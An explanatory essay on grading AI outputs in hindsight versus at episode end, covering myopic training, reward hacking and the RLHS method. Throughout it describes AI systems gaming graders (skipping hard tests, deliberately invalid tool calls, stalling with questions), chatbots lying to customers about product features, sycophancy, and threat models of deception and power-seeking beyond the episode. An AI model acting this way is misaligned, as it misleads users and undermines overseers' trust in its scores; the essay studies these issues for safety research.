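# Judging AI outputs after their consequences are known

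## Rewards that stop at the end of the episode

Hindsight evaluation means grading an AI system's output using information about what happened after the system produced it. Usually, a person or a program scores an answer when it arrives, and training uses that score to adjust the system regardless of what the answer later causes. Hindsight evaluation is appealing because it could catch answers that look good but turn out badly. It is also in tension with an older idea in AI safety, that a system is less dangerous if nothing beyond its present task can raise or lower its score.

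### How a score shapes a system

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat learning to keep a room at 70°F. At each step, the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It then receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that links each temperature to a choice. At first the policy is close to random, and the temperature swings wildly. Training shifts the policy towards choices that led to more reward, and after many attempts it settles on something sensible, such as heating whenever the room is below 70°F.

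An episode is the stretch of activity after which the designers score the system and treat its task as finished. The number of steps in it is the horizon. Where rewards arrive at several points in an episode, the training process adds them up, and it often gives later ones less weight. The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, fixes how much less. The total that counts for an action at step t is its return:

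Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The return is the discounted sum of rewards up to the last step of the episode, so a reward that would come after that step adds nothing, however large it is. Within the episode, discounting reduces distant rewards gradually. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts.

Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so chatbot developers use human judgment instead. The technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it starts from a language model that can already follow a user's question. Developers first collect judgments, for instance by asking people which of two answers is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, on those judgments to predict how people would rate new answers. Finally, the language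 model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training updates make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model limits how much the language model can change to raise its score.

Lambert explains that an episode in standard RLHF consists of one prompt and one answer, and that the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Developers usually apply no discount, because they score the answer as a single act. In longer conversations, an episode can span many steps, but the score still becomes final at some point.

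The score is a stand-in for what the designers want, and a policy can raise the score without doing what they want. Reward hacking means getting a high score through behaviour the designers would reject if they understood it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model that earns its reward by passing software tests and learns to label the difficult ones as tests to skip. Such a habit can be mechanical, without any reasoning about the grader.

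### Why a designer might want a short-sighted system

A training objective is myopic if it gives no credit or blame for anything after the current step or episode. Ordinary RL reinforces an action partly for what it makes possible later, but myopic optimization, as *MONA* (2025) defines it, counts only the reward for the next action. More often, a myopic objective counts all rewards up to the end of the episode.

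Suppose a company trains an agent to manage a shop's advertising and scores it on sales over ten years. Money, accounts, computing power and protection against being switched off would all help, almost regardless of how the market develops, so a capable agent has reason to acquire them early. If the score covers only one week, anything that would help only after that week adds nothing to the score, and time spent acquiring it is wasted. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) bases its picture of advanced AI on this point, describing many separate services that each deliver a bounded result in a bounded time. The picture relies on tasks that end. For example, a program that translates a sentence has no use for extra resources once it has finished.

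Short-sightedness should also remove the worry about deception. A system might behave well during training to protect some other aim, which it can pursue once the developers relax their supervision. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes this as giving up reward now for reward later. A system that never does this has no motive to deceive in this way.

A misaligned system would be easier to handle if its aims stopped at the end of the episode. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* compares a system that seeks reward only on its current episode with one that seeks reward for every copy of itself. To seize power, the first would have to succeed within the episode or make a deal with copies in other episodes. It would also have little reason to hide its character, since it wouldn't care about being withdrawn from service afterward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes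 a possible test based on this, in which developers would offer the system real control over its own training inside a sealed environment. A system that cared only about present reward should set its reward to the maximum, revealing its motive, unless it doubts the offer.

The safety gained from this cut-off depends on where the episode ends. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which may be smaller or larger than a single transcript. If a model does a task and then receives a separate reward for confessing its mistakes, the confession is its own episode. If a dozen transcripts receive one joint score, they form one episode. A system that receives its reward after building a single piece of software has hardly any time in which seizing power could increase its reward, while one that takes its entire deployment to be a single episode has plenty. Even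 within a very short episode, an agent whose score is its overseer's approval could gain by tampering with the overseer.

### The blind spot

Stopping rewards at the end of the episode removes the motive to arrange later events, but it also prevents those events from informing training. For example, a coding assistant might write the part of an online shop that numbers its orders. The code is tidy, the tests pass, a reviewer approves it, and the training process records a high reward. But the field that holds the order number has an upper limit, and after eight months the shop reaches it and stops taking orders. The score became final when the episode ended, a few minutes after it began, so training has reinforced the kind of work that failed.

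Real code shows the same delay, though mostly in milder forms. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected about 302,600 code changes that carried the signature of an AI assistant, from more than 6,000 public projects. They ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each change, attributed 484,366 problems to the assistants, and looked for those problems again in the latest version of each project. Of the problems they tracked, 22.7% were still there. About 89% of all the problems were "code smells", constructions that make a program harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it, so the 22.7% is not a failure rate. One case is closer to the imaginary shop. GitHub Copilot replaced a number in an Intel software library with a named constant but never defined the constant, which caused an error when the program ran. A maintainer fixed it more than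 three weeks later. A more careful check on delivery would have caught that error, but faults that depend on conditions that don't yet exist at the time of review are harder to catch.

Short-term scores can also push a system towards answers that seem good at first but worse later. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had become flattering and too ready to agree. OpenAI uses users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of its training signals. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's interactions with the chatbot change over time. As part of its remedy, it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

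The problem grows with the time a question takes to settle. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* imagines a forecasting model in 2032. Its developers could check predictions against events only when the answer came within about a month, so a reward model judged longer-range predictions immediately. The model's one-week and two-week forecasts are excellent. But when users ask in August about a November election, its reasoning is more polished than usual and less accurate, even on intermediate points where its short-range record suggests it could have been right. The story is fiction, but the mechanism requires no exotic assumptions, only that developers reward forecasts for looking good when they can't wait for the outcome.

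### What the updates respond to and what the system pursues

*Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training, in which the updates respond to nothing after the episode, from myopic cognition, in which the finished system gives no weight to what comes after the episode when it makes its own choices. The argument so far has assumed that the first yields the second. It may, but this is not guaranteed. Drexler points out that reward shapes behaviour during training, and that a trained agent then uses its skills without receiving any reward. At that stage it pursues whatever training happened to build into it.

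An RL agent can learn a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. In a well-known example, designers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. Seeking the coin and running right earned the same reward in training. Time horizons raise the same difficulty. If events in one episode have no effect on the next, a system that cares about later episodes can earn the same reward as one that does not, so training updates have little basis for favoring either.

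*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a toy game in which one episode deliberately affects the next, so that an agent's hidden concern for the future shows in its behavior. Pressing a button gives the agent +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next, while leaving it alone gives 0. An agent that counts only the present episode presses the button. An agent that gives the next episode a weight w values a press at 1 − 10w, so it leaves the button alone when w exceeds 0.1. Pressing is therefore the reassuring choice, even though it loses nine points overall, because an agent that leaves the button alone has the concern for future reward that deception requires.

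Myopic training encourages pressing the button, since the update after each episode includes the +1 but never links the later −10 to the press that caused it. An agent that cares only about the current episode might still refrain if it believes that the agents in earlier episodes reason exactly as it does. If it presses, they presumably pressed too, so it gets +1 and an inherited −10, for a total of −9. If it refrains, they presumably refrained too, and it gets 0. Uncertainty can have a similar effect. In a variant of the game, a press takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that does not know its step number does better in expectation by not pressing if it thinks the chance of being past step 1,000 is above 10%.

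These routes require a rather philosophical agent, and training may close them. A reader commenting on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that common RL methods reinforce individual actions, so they would weaken this kind of cooperation wherever it reduced reward in training. A simpler objection is that myopia limits how far ahead an agent's aim reaches, but not what the aim is. A perfectly myopic agent could have the short-term goal of not pressing the button, and would still give the worrying answer.

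The game also assumes that the agent pursues reward, and some recent evidence suggests that training can make models more likely to do so. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several stages of one RL run that had no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader favoured a certain coding style and the user or developer favoured the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in style between the copies then showed whose wishes the model followed. The grader's influence grew from the early versions to the late ones, while the influence of the other authorities changed much less. When the researchers asked one late version for a random odd number and included a stray note that a grader rewarded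 even ones, it answered 4. The experiment measured whom the model tries to please, not how far ahead it looks.

There are mainly informed guesses about whether a cut-off in the training process carries over to a system's aims. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* gives a 55% chance that near-future systems that seek reward will care only about the current episode. It gives a 25% chance that they will care about later episodes and behave strategically in training to protect that aim, and a 20% chance that they will care about later episodes without such a strategy. One reason to doubt that they will care only about the current episode is that the text models learn from treats an AI as a single being with a name, so a model may come to count the reward of every copy as its own. The paper presents these odds as tentative, but they leave a 45% chance that the cut-off does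 not carry over.

Hindsight evaluation would move the cut-off later. If the grade stayed open for eight months, the order-numbering code would lose its high mark when the shop stopped, and the updates would respond to the failure. But anything else that happened in those months could also change the grade, because those months would now be part of the incentivized episode, the period whose consequences reach the updates. The assistant could earn the better grade by writing code that lasts, or by making sure that nobody reports the fault. Researchers say a system has a control incentive when it can raise its score by controlling an event in this way. Waiting for the consequences before grading may therefore bring back the reason to influence the future.

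## What hindsight evaluation is and what forms it takes

Grading the order-numbering code after eight months instead of on delivery would change both when the grade is given and what information it is based on. Either can change without the other. If a reviewer rereads the code after eight months without hearing what became of the shop, the grade comes late but takes no consequences into account. If a language model writes a plausible account of the shop's next two years, and the reviewer reads it before scoring the code on the day of delivery, the grade depends on consequences, although invented ones, and arrives within minutes.

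In hindsight evaluation, the judge grades an AI output using information about later events, whether observed or simulated. Foresight evaluation takes place before the output has had any consequences, so the judge relies on what they expect to follow.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines a foresight value and a hindsight value for acting on a chatbot's advice. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, gains 1 by buying a suitable set and loses 1 by buying an unsuitable one. After talking to the chatbot, the shopper is 90% sure that a certain set qualifies. The foresight value of buying it weights the two outcomes by the shopper's beliefs, giving 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The hindsight value instead uses probabilities from a separate model of the world, which the conversation does not affect. If that model has the right specifications and the set is only 4K, the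 hindsight value is −1. A chatbot can therefore raise the foresight value just by sounding more confident, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading the shopper to a better decision.

### Four sources of later information

| Form | What the grade depends on | The order-numbering code as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Re-grading | The same output, read by a better-informed judge | A database specialist rereads the code and notices the upper limit |
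| Revealed facts | Facts that the output could not have changed | The database's supplier publishes the limit, which the assistant had overstated |
| Real effects | Events that the output helped to cause | The shop stops taking orders |
| Simulated effects | Events that a model generates | A model plays out two years of orders, and the field fills up |

Re-grading is only loosely a form of hindsight evaluation, because it changes the judge but doesn't consider anything the output caused. A better judge can still overturn many grades. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions on which automatic graders had failed every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In three question sets drawn from public sources, the physicists blamed the grader or the question in 148 of 152 cases, and the model in four. One grader had given no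 credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the official answer was (√6/18)P, which is the same value. The physicists reviewed only failures, so they could not find answers that had wrongly passed.

Re-grading also finds outputs that passed but should have failed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes stronger tests for SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers use to compare coding systems. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 AI-written fixes that had passed the old ones, or about 20%. Re-grading can therefore address the blind spot for mistakes already present in the output, such as the constant that Copilot never defined, but it is much less effective for faults that people would notice only because of later events.

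A judge can use revealed facts to check claims that could not be checked at the time. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, people shopped with a chatbot's help for an item that had to meet a stated requirement. They rated the service, learned whether the item they had chosen met the requirement, and rated the service again. For a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5. The chatbot could not improve the second rating by changing a fact about the product, such as a television's resolution, but it could affect whether the shopper learned that fact. Only buyers learned whether the item was suitable, so a chatbot could have avoided a bad second rating by talking people out of buying.

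Of these sources, only real effects can expose a fault nobody thought to look for, such as the shop's full order field. But other causes also shape real events, and the output may have influenced those causes. *SalesLoop* (Zhang, 2026) describes a model that ranks a car maker's potential customers so that sales staff know whom to contact. Whether a customer buys depends partly on their interest and partly on the staff's effort, and staff put the most effort into the customers at the top of the list. The ranking therefore helps cause the sales that are later used to judge whether it was right. A model trained on past sales can also come to favour people who are easy to follow up over people who want the car more.

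Simulating consequences lets a judge see a bad outcome without waiting for it to happen or anyone suffering it. In the training method of Liang and colleagues, a language model simulates what a customer does after receiving advice and what results, and the judge sees this before giving a rating. They call it partial hindsight when the simulation reveals only part of the outcome, and oracle hindsight when it reveals all of it. Simulation can reveal foreseeable consequences that a judge reading only the advice would overlook, but only if it represents their causes. For example, a simulated shop runs out of order numbers only if the simulation includes the limit on the order number field.

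### Similar methods

Much current training already rewards outcomes of a kind. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training on verifiable rewards, in which known answers, unit tests or formal checkers decide the score. A unit test runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The test runs after the model has written the code, but still within the episode, under conditions somebody chose beforehand, and before anyone relies on the code. The order-numbering code, for example, passed its tests. Simulated effects come closest to unit tests, since both can be ready before the score becomes final, and the difference between them is one of degree. A test examines what the code does, while a simulation follows what happens to the people who use it.

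Supervision of reasoning steps means grading each step of a model's reasoning, such as each line of a mathematics solution, instead of only the final answer. A grader can score a line with foresight, by judging whether it looks sound, or in hindsight, by having a program continue from that line many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. *MONA* proposes rewarding steps based on approval given in advance, and it rules out several automatic ways of scoring steps because they depend on observed consequences.

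Hindsight experience replay is a technique for training agents, often simulated robots, that rarely reach their goals. If a robot arm tries to push a block to one spot and the block ends up somewhere else, the training process stores a second copy of the attempt with the place where the block stopped as the goal. The failed attempt becomes a successful example of reaching a different goal. Despite its name, the technique isn't a form of hindsight evaluation, because changing the goal adds no information about whether the original action was good.

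A reward model trained on past outcomes is harder to classify. Tong and colleagues trained a judge model on about 720,000 pairs of scientific papers, matched by field and date, to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. They then used it to reward another model for proposing research ideas. The second model wrote several ideas for each prompt, the judge compared every idea with every other, and an idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The judge was trained on the citations of other people's papers, but it grades a new idea immediately, and nobody observes what becomes of that idea. This is therefore foresight evaluation, even though the judge was trained with hindsight, and its grades can be wrong when a new output differs from the old ones in a way that matters.

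### Hard cases

Scoring a forecast when its question resolves is hindsight evaluation, and its form depends on whether the forecast can affect the outcome. Next week's rainfall is a revealed fact, because no forecast can change it. If a widely read prediction that a bank will fail starts a run on the bank, the failure is partly a real effect of the prediction. This distinction doesn't depend on the delay between forecast and scoring. A developer who tests a model on questions about last year, using only information from before that year, can grade the answers immediately.

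Suppose a developer records a provisional reward for code an AI wrote for an online shop, then corrects it six months later. The kind of evaluation depends on why the developer corrected the reward, not when. If a more careful reviewer found a bug, the developer has re-graded the output, whereas if the shop stopped taking orders, the new grade reflects a real effect of the code. In either case, the system learns from the correction only if a later training update uses it.

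A user may complain in their next message, seconds after the answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, receives a full sentence, and objects. The objection is a later event if the episode ended with the answer, but ordinary feedback within the episode if the episode is the whole conversation. Its content resembles re-grading, since the answer had visibly broken the instruction. By contrast, a user who writes that the suggested code crashed is reporting a real effect.

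Their training method works on individual tokens, the words or parts of words in which a model writes. The model computes the probability of each token in the answer twice, once from the conversation so far and once with the user's next message added. The training signal for a token is

A = log (probability with the later message ÷ probability without it).

If the complaint lowers a token's probability from 0.4 to 0.1, the signal is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4, and training makes that token less likely in similar situations. Kleine Buening and colleagues applied this to 14,000 real conversations. The open model Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test. The smaller Qwen3-4B also improved on both but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on a set of hard prompts. The answers in these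 conversations came from older OpenAI models, so users were not complaining about answers from the models being trained.

User feedback is plentiful in chat logs. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the user messages in a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of the messages, the user tried again with a clarification or some other feedback, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. A method that learns from these messages will therefore get feedback mostly from users who wanted something different, and little from those who were content and left.

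A single patient's recovery is poor evidence that a medical recommendation was good, because many patients would have recovered anyway. Judging the recommendation by its effects requires a comparison across many patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran one at 16 clinics in Kenya in 2025, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without an AI tool that checked their notes and flagged concerns, and experts then determined which of 9,691 patients had a treatment failure within 14 days. According to the medical information service epocrates, the failure rate was 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

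The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that experienced clinicians, who did not know which records involved the AI, rated documentation and treatment planning higher where it had helped. Treatment outcomes are not necessarily a better guide here than these ratings. Treatment failed so rarely that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, whereas the reviewers could grade every record they read.

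### Uses outside forecasting

The quickest documented feedback loop is in software. The coding tool Cursor trains its model, Composer, on how users respond to its work, usually within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that the company could release a retrained version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

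Training also produced two reward hacks. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad grade. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both. Each hack let the model avoid a bad result by leaving nothing to grade, much as the shopping chatbot could have done by discouraging a purchase.

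Zhang's sales model waits longer. Each month it learns from which customers committed to buying a car within 30 days. A customer who did not buy brings no reward. One who did brings

reward = 1/log₂(rank + 1) × (1 − days/30),

where rank is the customer's place on the list and days is the time until the purchase. A sale after 15 days to the customer at the top of the list earns 0.5, and the same sale to the customer in 1,000th place earns about 0.05. For 160 days, 140 sales specialists in two Chinese provinces worked from this model's rankings, and another 140 worked from a version that never received an update. The updated model's groups made 4.7% more sales in one province (2,142 against 2,046) and 8.7% more in the other (2,653 against 2,441).

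The reward is largest for sales to customers the model ranked high. Those customers also get the most attention, so a high ranking could partly cause the sale that seems to confirm it. That effect alone would not raise total sales, which did rise. Fresher data might also explain the gain, since the comparison model was frozen, but an offline test suggests it is not the main explanation. With new data but a simpler training objective, the share of buyers among the top 10,000 customers rose from 6.37% to 6.61%, while the full method reached 7.56%.

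Where results are rare or slow, developers tend to train a predictor on past results and use its predictions as the reward when training a model. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictor built from pairs of old advertisements that differed only in their text, so that a difference in clicks was more likely to come from the wording. The researchers used it to train a model that suggests advertising text, which they tested for ten weeks with about 35,000 advertisers. Advertisers who had this model got a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those who had a model trained to imitate selected examples.

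Users of Meta's chatbot attach a heart to only about one message in a thousand, so Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict hearts. The chatbot version trained with the most weight on this prediction received 28% more hearts in a live test, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell in offline tests. Optimizing too strongly for predicted hearts also led to repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They did not train on continued use itself, and they warn that signals so far in the future can be much harder to model.

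Research on scientific ideas has used much longer delays. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) took computer science papers from 2010 to 2024 and counted their citations in March 2026, between one and sixteen years after publication. They trained a reward model to place an idea in one of five classes of citations per year. It chose the right class 48% of the time, against 27.7% for GPT-5 without such training. They then used the reward model to train an idea generator. Judges compared its ideas with historical ones that had the same research goal, and the share they rated as having impact rose from 30.7% to 51.7%. The long delay applies only to the training data, since the judges rated the new ideas before their actual impact was known.

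*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) graded research ideas by comparing them with papers published later. One system generated 100 ideas after searching literature from before June 2023, and another generated 100 from a topic name alone. A program looked for similar papers among 27,589 published over the following 30 months and gave each idea the score of its most successful match, based on citations and on whether a leading conference had accepted the paper. Ideas from the system that searched the literature averaged 0.297, and those from the other averaged 0.119. An AI judge that read only the ideas rated the two sets almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. It gave 8 out of 10 to a broad proposal for a game-theoretic approach to AI alignment that matched none of the later papers.

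The later papers are revealed facts, since other people wrote them without seeing the ideas. However, both systems ran on a language model whose training data extended to December 2023, so that data may have included some of the "future" papers. This probably affects the scores themselves more than the gap between the two systems, because both used the same model. The scoring also favours ideas that resemble what researchers went on to do anyway, and gives zero to a good idea that nobody pursued in those 30 months.

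## Showing evaluators simulated outcomes

In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a judge sees simulated consequences before rating a chatbot's advice. Liang and colleagues presented the method at a workshop in 2024, and their expanded version of July 2026 covers advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. RLHS does much better on these tasks than training on immediate ratings. The tasks give the system little influence over the consequences, so it is less clear how far the results apply to cases where it has more.

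### From advice to training

In the shopping task, the chatbot's prompt lists three products with their prices and features. A second, much larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays a customer who sees the same products without their features, and sometimes without their prices. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and asks the chatbot which products meet it.

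The customer then decides whether to buy option A, B or C, or to buy nothing. A world model, which generates what happens after an action, produces the outcome, such as whether the chosen television has 8K resolution. The model that played the customer then acts as the evaluator. It reviews its dealings with two shops, including the outcomes, and picks the one whose service was more satisfactory. Liang and colleagues used comparisons because people tend to rate a service against their earlier experiences. In the baseline, the evaluator compares the two shops without learning the outcomes.

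The researchers then train the chatbot on these comparisons, using one of two standard algorithms. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), they follow the usual RLHF steps of training a reward model on the comparisons and then using it to score the chatbot's new answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the preferred conversation in each stored pair more likely relative to the other, without a reward model.

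With both algorithms, the researchers run the simulation while collecting comparisons, before they train the chatbot. When PPO scores a new answer, the reward model estimates how an evaluator who had seen the outcome would have judged it, but no world model simulates the purchase that the answer would lead to. So although the comparisons are hindsight evaluation, the scores during PPO are closer to foresight, like those of the judge that learned from citations and then graded new research ideas. Skipping the simulation during PPO saves a lot of computing, since producing the comparisons alone took more than two days, but it makes the chatbot's score depend on how well the reward model works on answers unlike those in the comparisons.

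### Why confident words raise only one of the values

After the conversation, the customer acts and events follow. The utility of one course of events is the discounted sum of what the customer gains or loses at each step:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the customer's action, r is the resulting gain or loss, and γ is the discount factor. The error from stopping the sum after a limited number of steps shrinks as that number grows.

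Many courses of events are possible, so the definitions use an average. EU(s, z) is the average utility when the world starts in state s and the customer acts on the state of mind z that the conversation left behind. The state of mind includes beliefs about the products, and it could also include a mood. The two values are then:

Foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the customer's beliefs, b(s | z)

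Hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the world model's beliefs, P(s | w)

Here w is the information available to the world model. In the foresight value, the state of mind z determines both what the customer does and what the customer expects to happen, so a chatbot that makes the customer more optimistic raises the foresight value without improving anything. In the hindsight value, z still determines what the customer does, but the expected results come from the world model.

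One of the published test conversations shows how foresight and hindsight values can rank the same answers differently. The customer wanted 8K resolution, but all three televisions had 4K. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that options A and C had 8K, and the customer bought A for $1,021, pleased to have saved $465 over C. If the claim left the customer 90% sure that A had 8K, the foresight value of the purchase was 0.8, as in the earlier example. An honest answer would have led to no purchase, worth 0, so the lie ranks higher on immediate feedback. In hindsight the lie is worth −1 and honesty is still worth 0, so the honest answer ranks higher. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that none of the televisions had 8K.

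### Shops, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues generate their products by combining short descriptions. Each television has eight attributes, including resolution, refresh rate and the ability to play 3D films. The description of each attribute is positive, negative or unspecified, which gives 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations. The unspecified attributes matter because the chatbot may guess at them. In another test conversation, the listing for the cheapest television did not specify whether it could play 3D films. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that it could, while the one trained with hindsight said that this was not specified.

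The restaurant task works the same way, with attributes such as how fresh the fish is at a Japanese restaurant or where an American one gets its beef. Course attributes include the instructor's background, the certificate and how long students keep access. For each chatbot, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. They then tested the shopping chatbots on 1,200 further scenarios.

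They measured success by the customer's true utility, which does not depend on anyone's rating. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item that fails the customer's requirement scores −1. A suitable item scores 1 if the customer has no preference about price. If the customer wants a low price, it scores the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. For example, suppose a price-conscious customer needs 8K resolution, and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the more expensive one scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77.

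The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, a small open model, trained with PPO. The researchers rescaled the simulated customers' satisfaction ratings to run from −1 to 1. Unlike partial hindsight, oracle hindsight covers all the other products.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, with outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | +0.12 |
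| Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | +0.24 |

A utility of −0.71 is very bad. Only unsuitable purchases count below zero, at −1 each, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that failed their requirement. Yet the customers were almost perfectly satisfied when they gave their ratings. A developer who watched only those ratings would have concluded that hindsight had made the chatbot much worse. The positive scores are better than they look because the highest possible average is below 1. In some scenarios no product qualifies, and the best advice is to buy nothing.

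With DPO, immediate feedback did less harm, at −0.51, and partial hindsight again reached +0.18. PPO probably does more harm because the chatbot keeps writing new answers during training, which gives it more chances to find answers the reward model overrates.

Oracle hindsight added little to partial hindsight. Liang and colleagues conclude that the harm comes mainly from customers mispredicting the consequences, and less from their limited view of the facts. But a simpler explanation is that a customer's utility depends mostly on whether the item they bought is suitable, so learning about that item already supplies most of the relevant facts.

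The remaining facts do matter in one failure that the researchers report. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight falsely said that only A met the requirement, and the customer bought it. An evaluator who learned only about that dishwasher would have had no reason to complain, because its racks were adjustable. But the customer paid $180 more than B cost, and the researchers' formula valued the purchase at 770/950, or 0.81.

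### What a simulation adds for the judge

Utility was 0.06 lower when the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes than when the 70-billion-parameter model did, a gap not much larger than the reported uncertainty. This is encouraging because developers of the most advanced systems have no stronger model to use as a simulator. But it raises the question of how a model's own predictions could improve its training.

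The simulation may contain nothing new and only draw the judge's attention to something it already knows. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to test this. A model scores possible actions using notes on their simulated results. The researchers compare the model's own notes with notes from a different model, which may contain knowledge the scorer lacks. They also correct the model's own notes on whether an action would work at all, to see whether this recovers the benefit of true outcomes. A similar comparison in RLHS would show whether its evaluator benefits from new information or from the reminder to consider what the customer ended up with.

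*Augur* (2026) measured how a simulation affected language models' verdicts on 50 product and policy decisions. The models saw either a decision's title alone or the title with a simulation of how invented people would react over time, and the prompts were otherwise identical. Overall, the simulation missed the researchers' preset target, which included an average gain of six percentage points. But the effect varied with how much the model could already work out from the title. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 46% to 66%, as the simulation corrected 15 of its verdicts and made 5 others wrong. Claude Opus's accuracy fell from 84% with the titles alone to 80% with the simulation.

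The customer in the shopping task resembles GPT-5.2 in this respect, because the researchers deliberately hide the features that decide whether a purchase is good. RLHS should therefore help less when a judge can already see what makes an answer good or bad, such as an arithmetic mistake on the page.

### Results with real customers

For the experiment in which people rated a chatbot before and after learning the outcome, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants in the United States through the research platform Prolific. The two chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, one using immediate feedback and the other using partial hindsight. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used the first chatbot and ten used the second. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price before deciding what to buy. After the second rating, buyers chose whether to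 keep the item or return it.

The immediate ratings were nearly equal, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. After buyers learned the outcome, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. Average utility was −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for the second. The regret rate, which the researchers based on returns, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second. A company that compared the two chatbots by their immediate ratings might have released the worse one.

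People who gave the hindsight-trained chatbot higher immediate ratings also tended to get higher utility, while the other chatbot's immediate ratings had no significant relation to utility. Hindsight training therefore made even the immediate ratings more informative, presumably because customers who felt well advised had usually received good advice.

The differences are large, and chance variation between participants is very unlikely to explain them. However, the researchers generated the chatbots' answers in advance, so all 200 people were reacting to answers from only ten scenarios. The reported fall in the rate of false statements, from 80% to 0%, also comes from those ten. Participants spent none of their own money, and the researchers assigned the requirement. The study is good evidence that people prefer accurate advice about a stated requirement once they can check it, but weaker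 evidence about advice whose value depends on personal taste or takes months to become clear.

The training relied on simulated customers, so the researchers checked whether these behaved like real ones. They gave each of ten training scenarios to 30 people and compared the majority's choices with those of Llama-3.1-70B. The model's preferred shop matched the majority's in every scenario, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Using the majority's choice hides disagreement between individuals, and these scenarios have an unusually clear standard because the item either meets the requirement or doesn't.

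Simulated judges do much worse when the standard is less clear. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four AI judges tried to predict which parts of a personalized research tool's output its users had disliked. They had six worked examples and the same material as the users. The researchers matched each disliked output with two that the same user had liked, so a judge that always answered "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. The four judges did no better than that.

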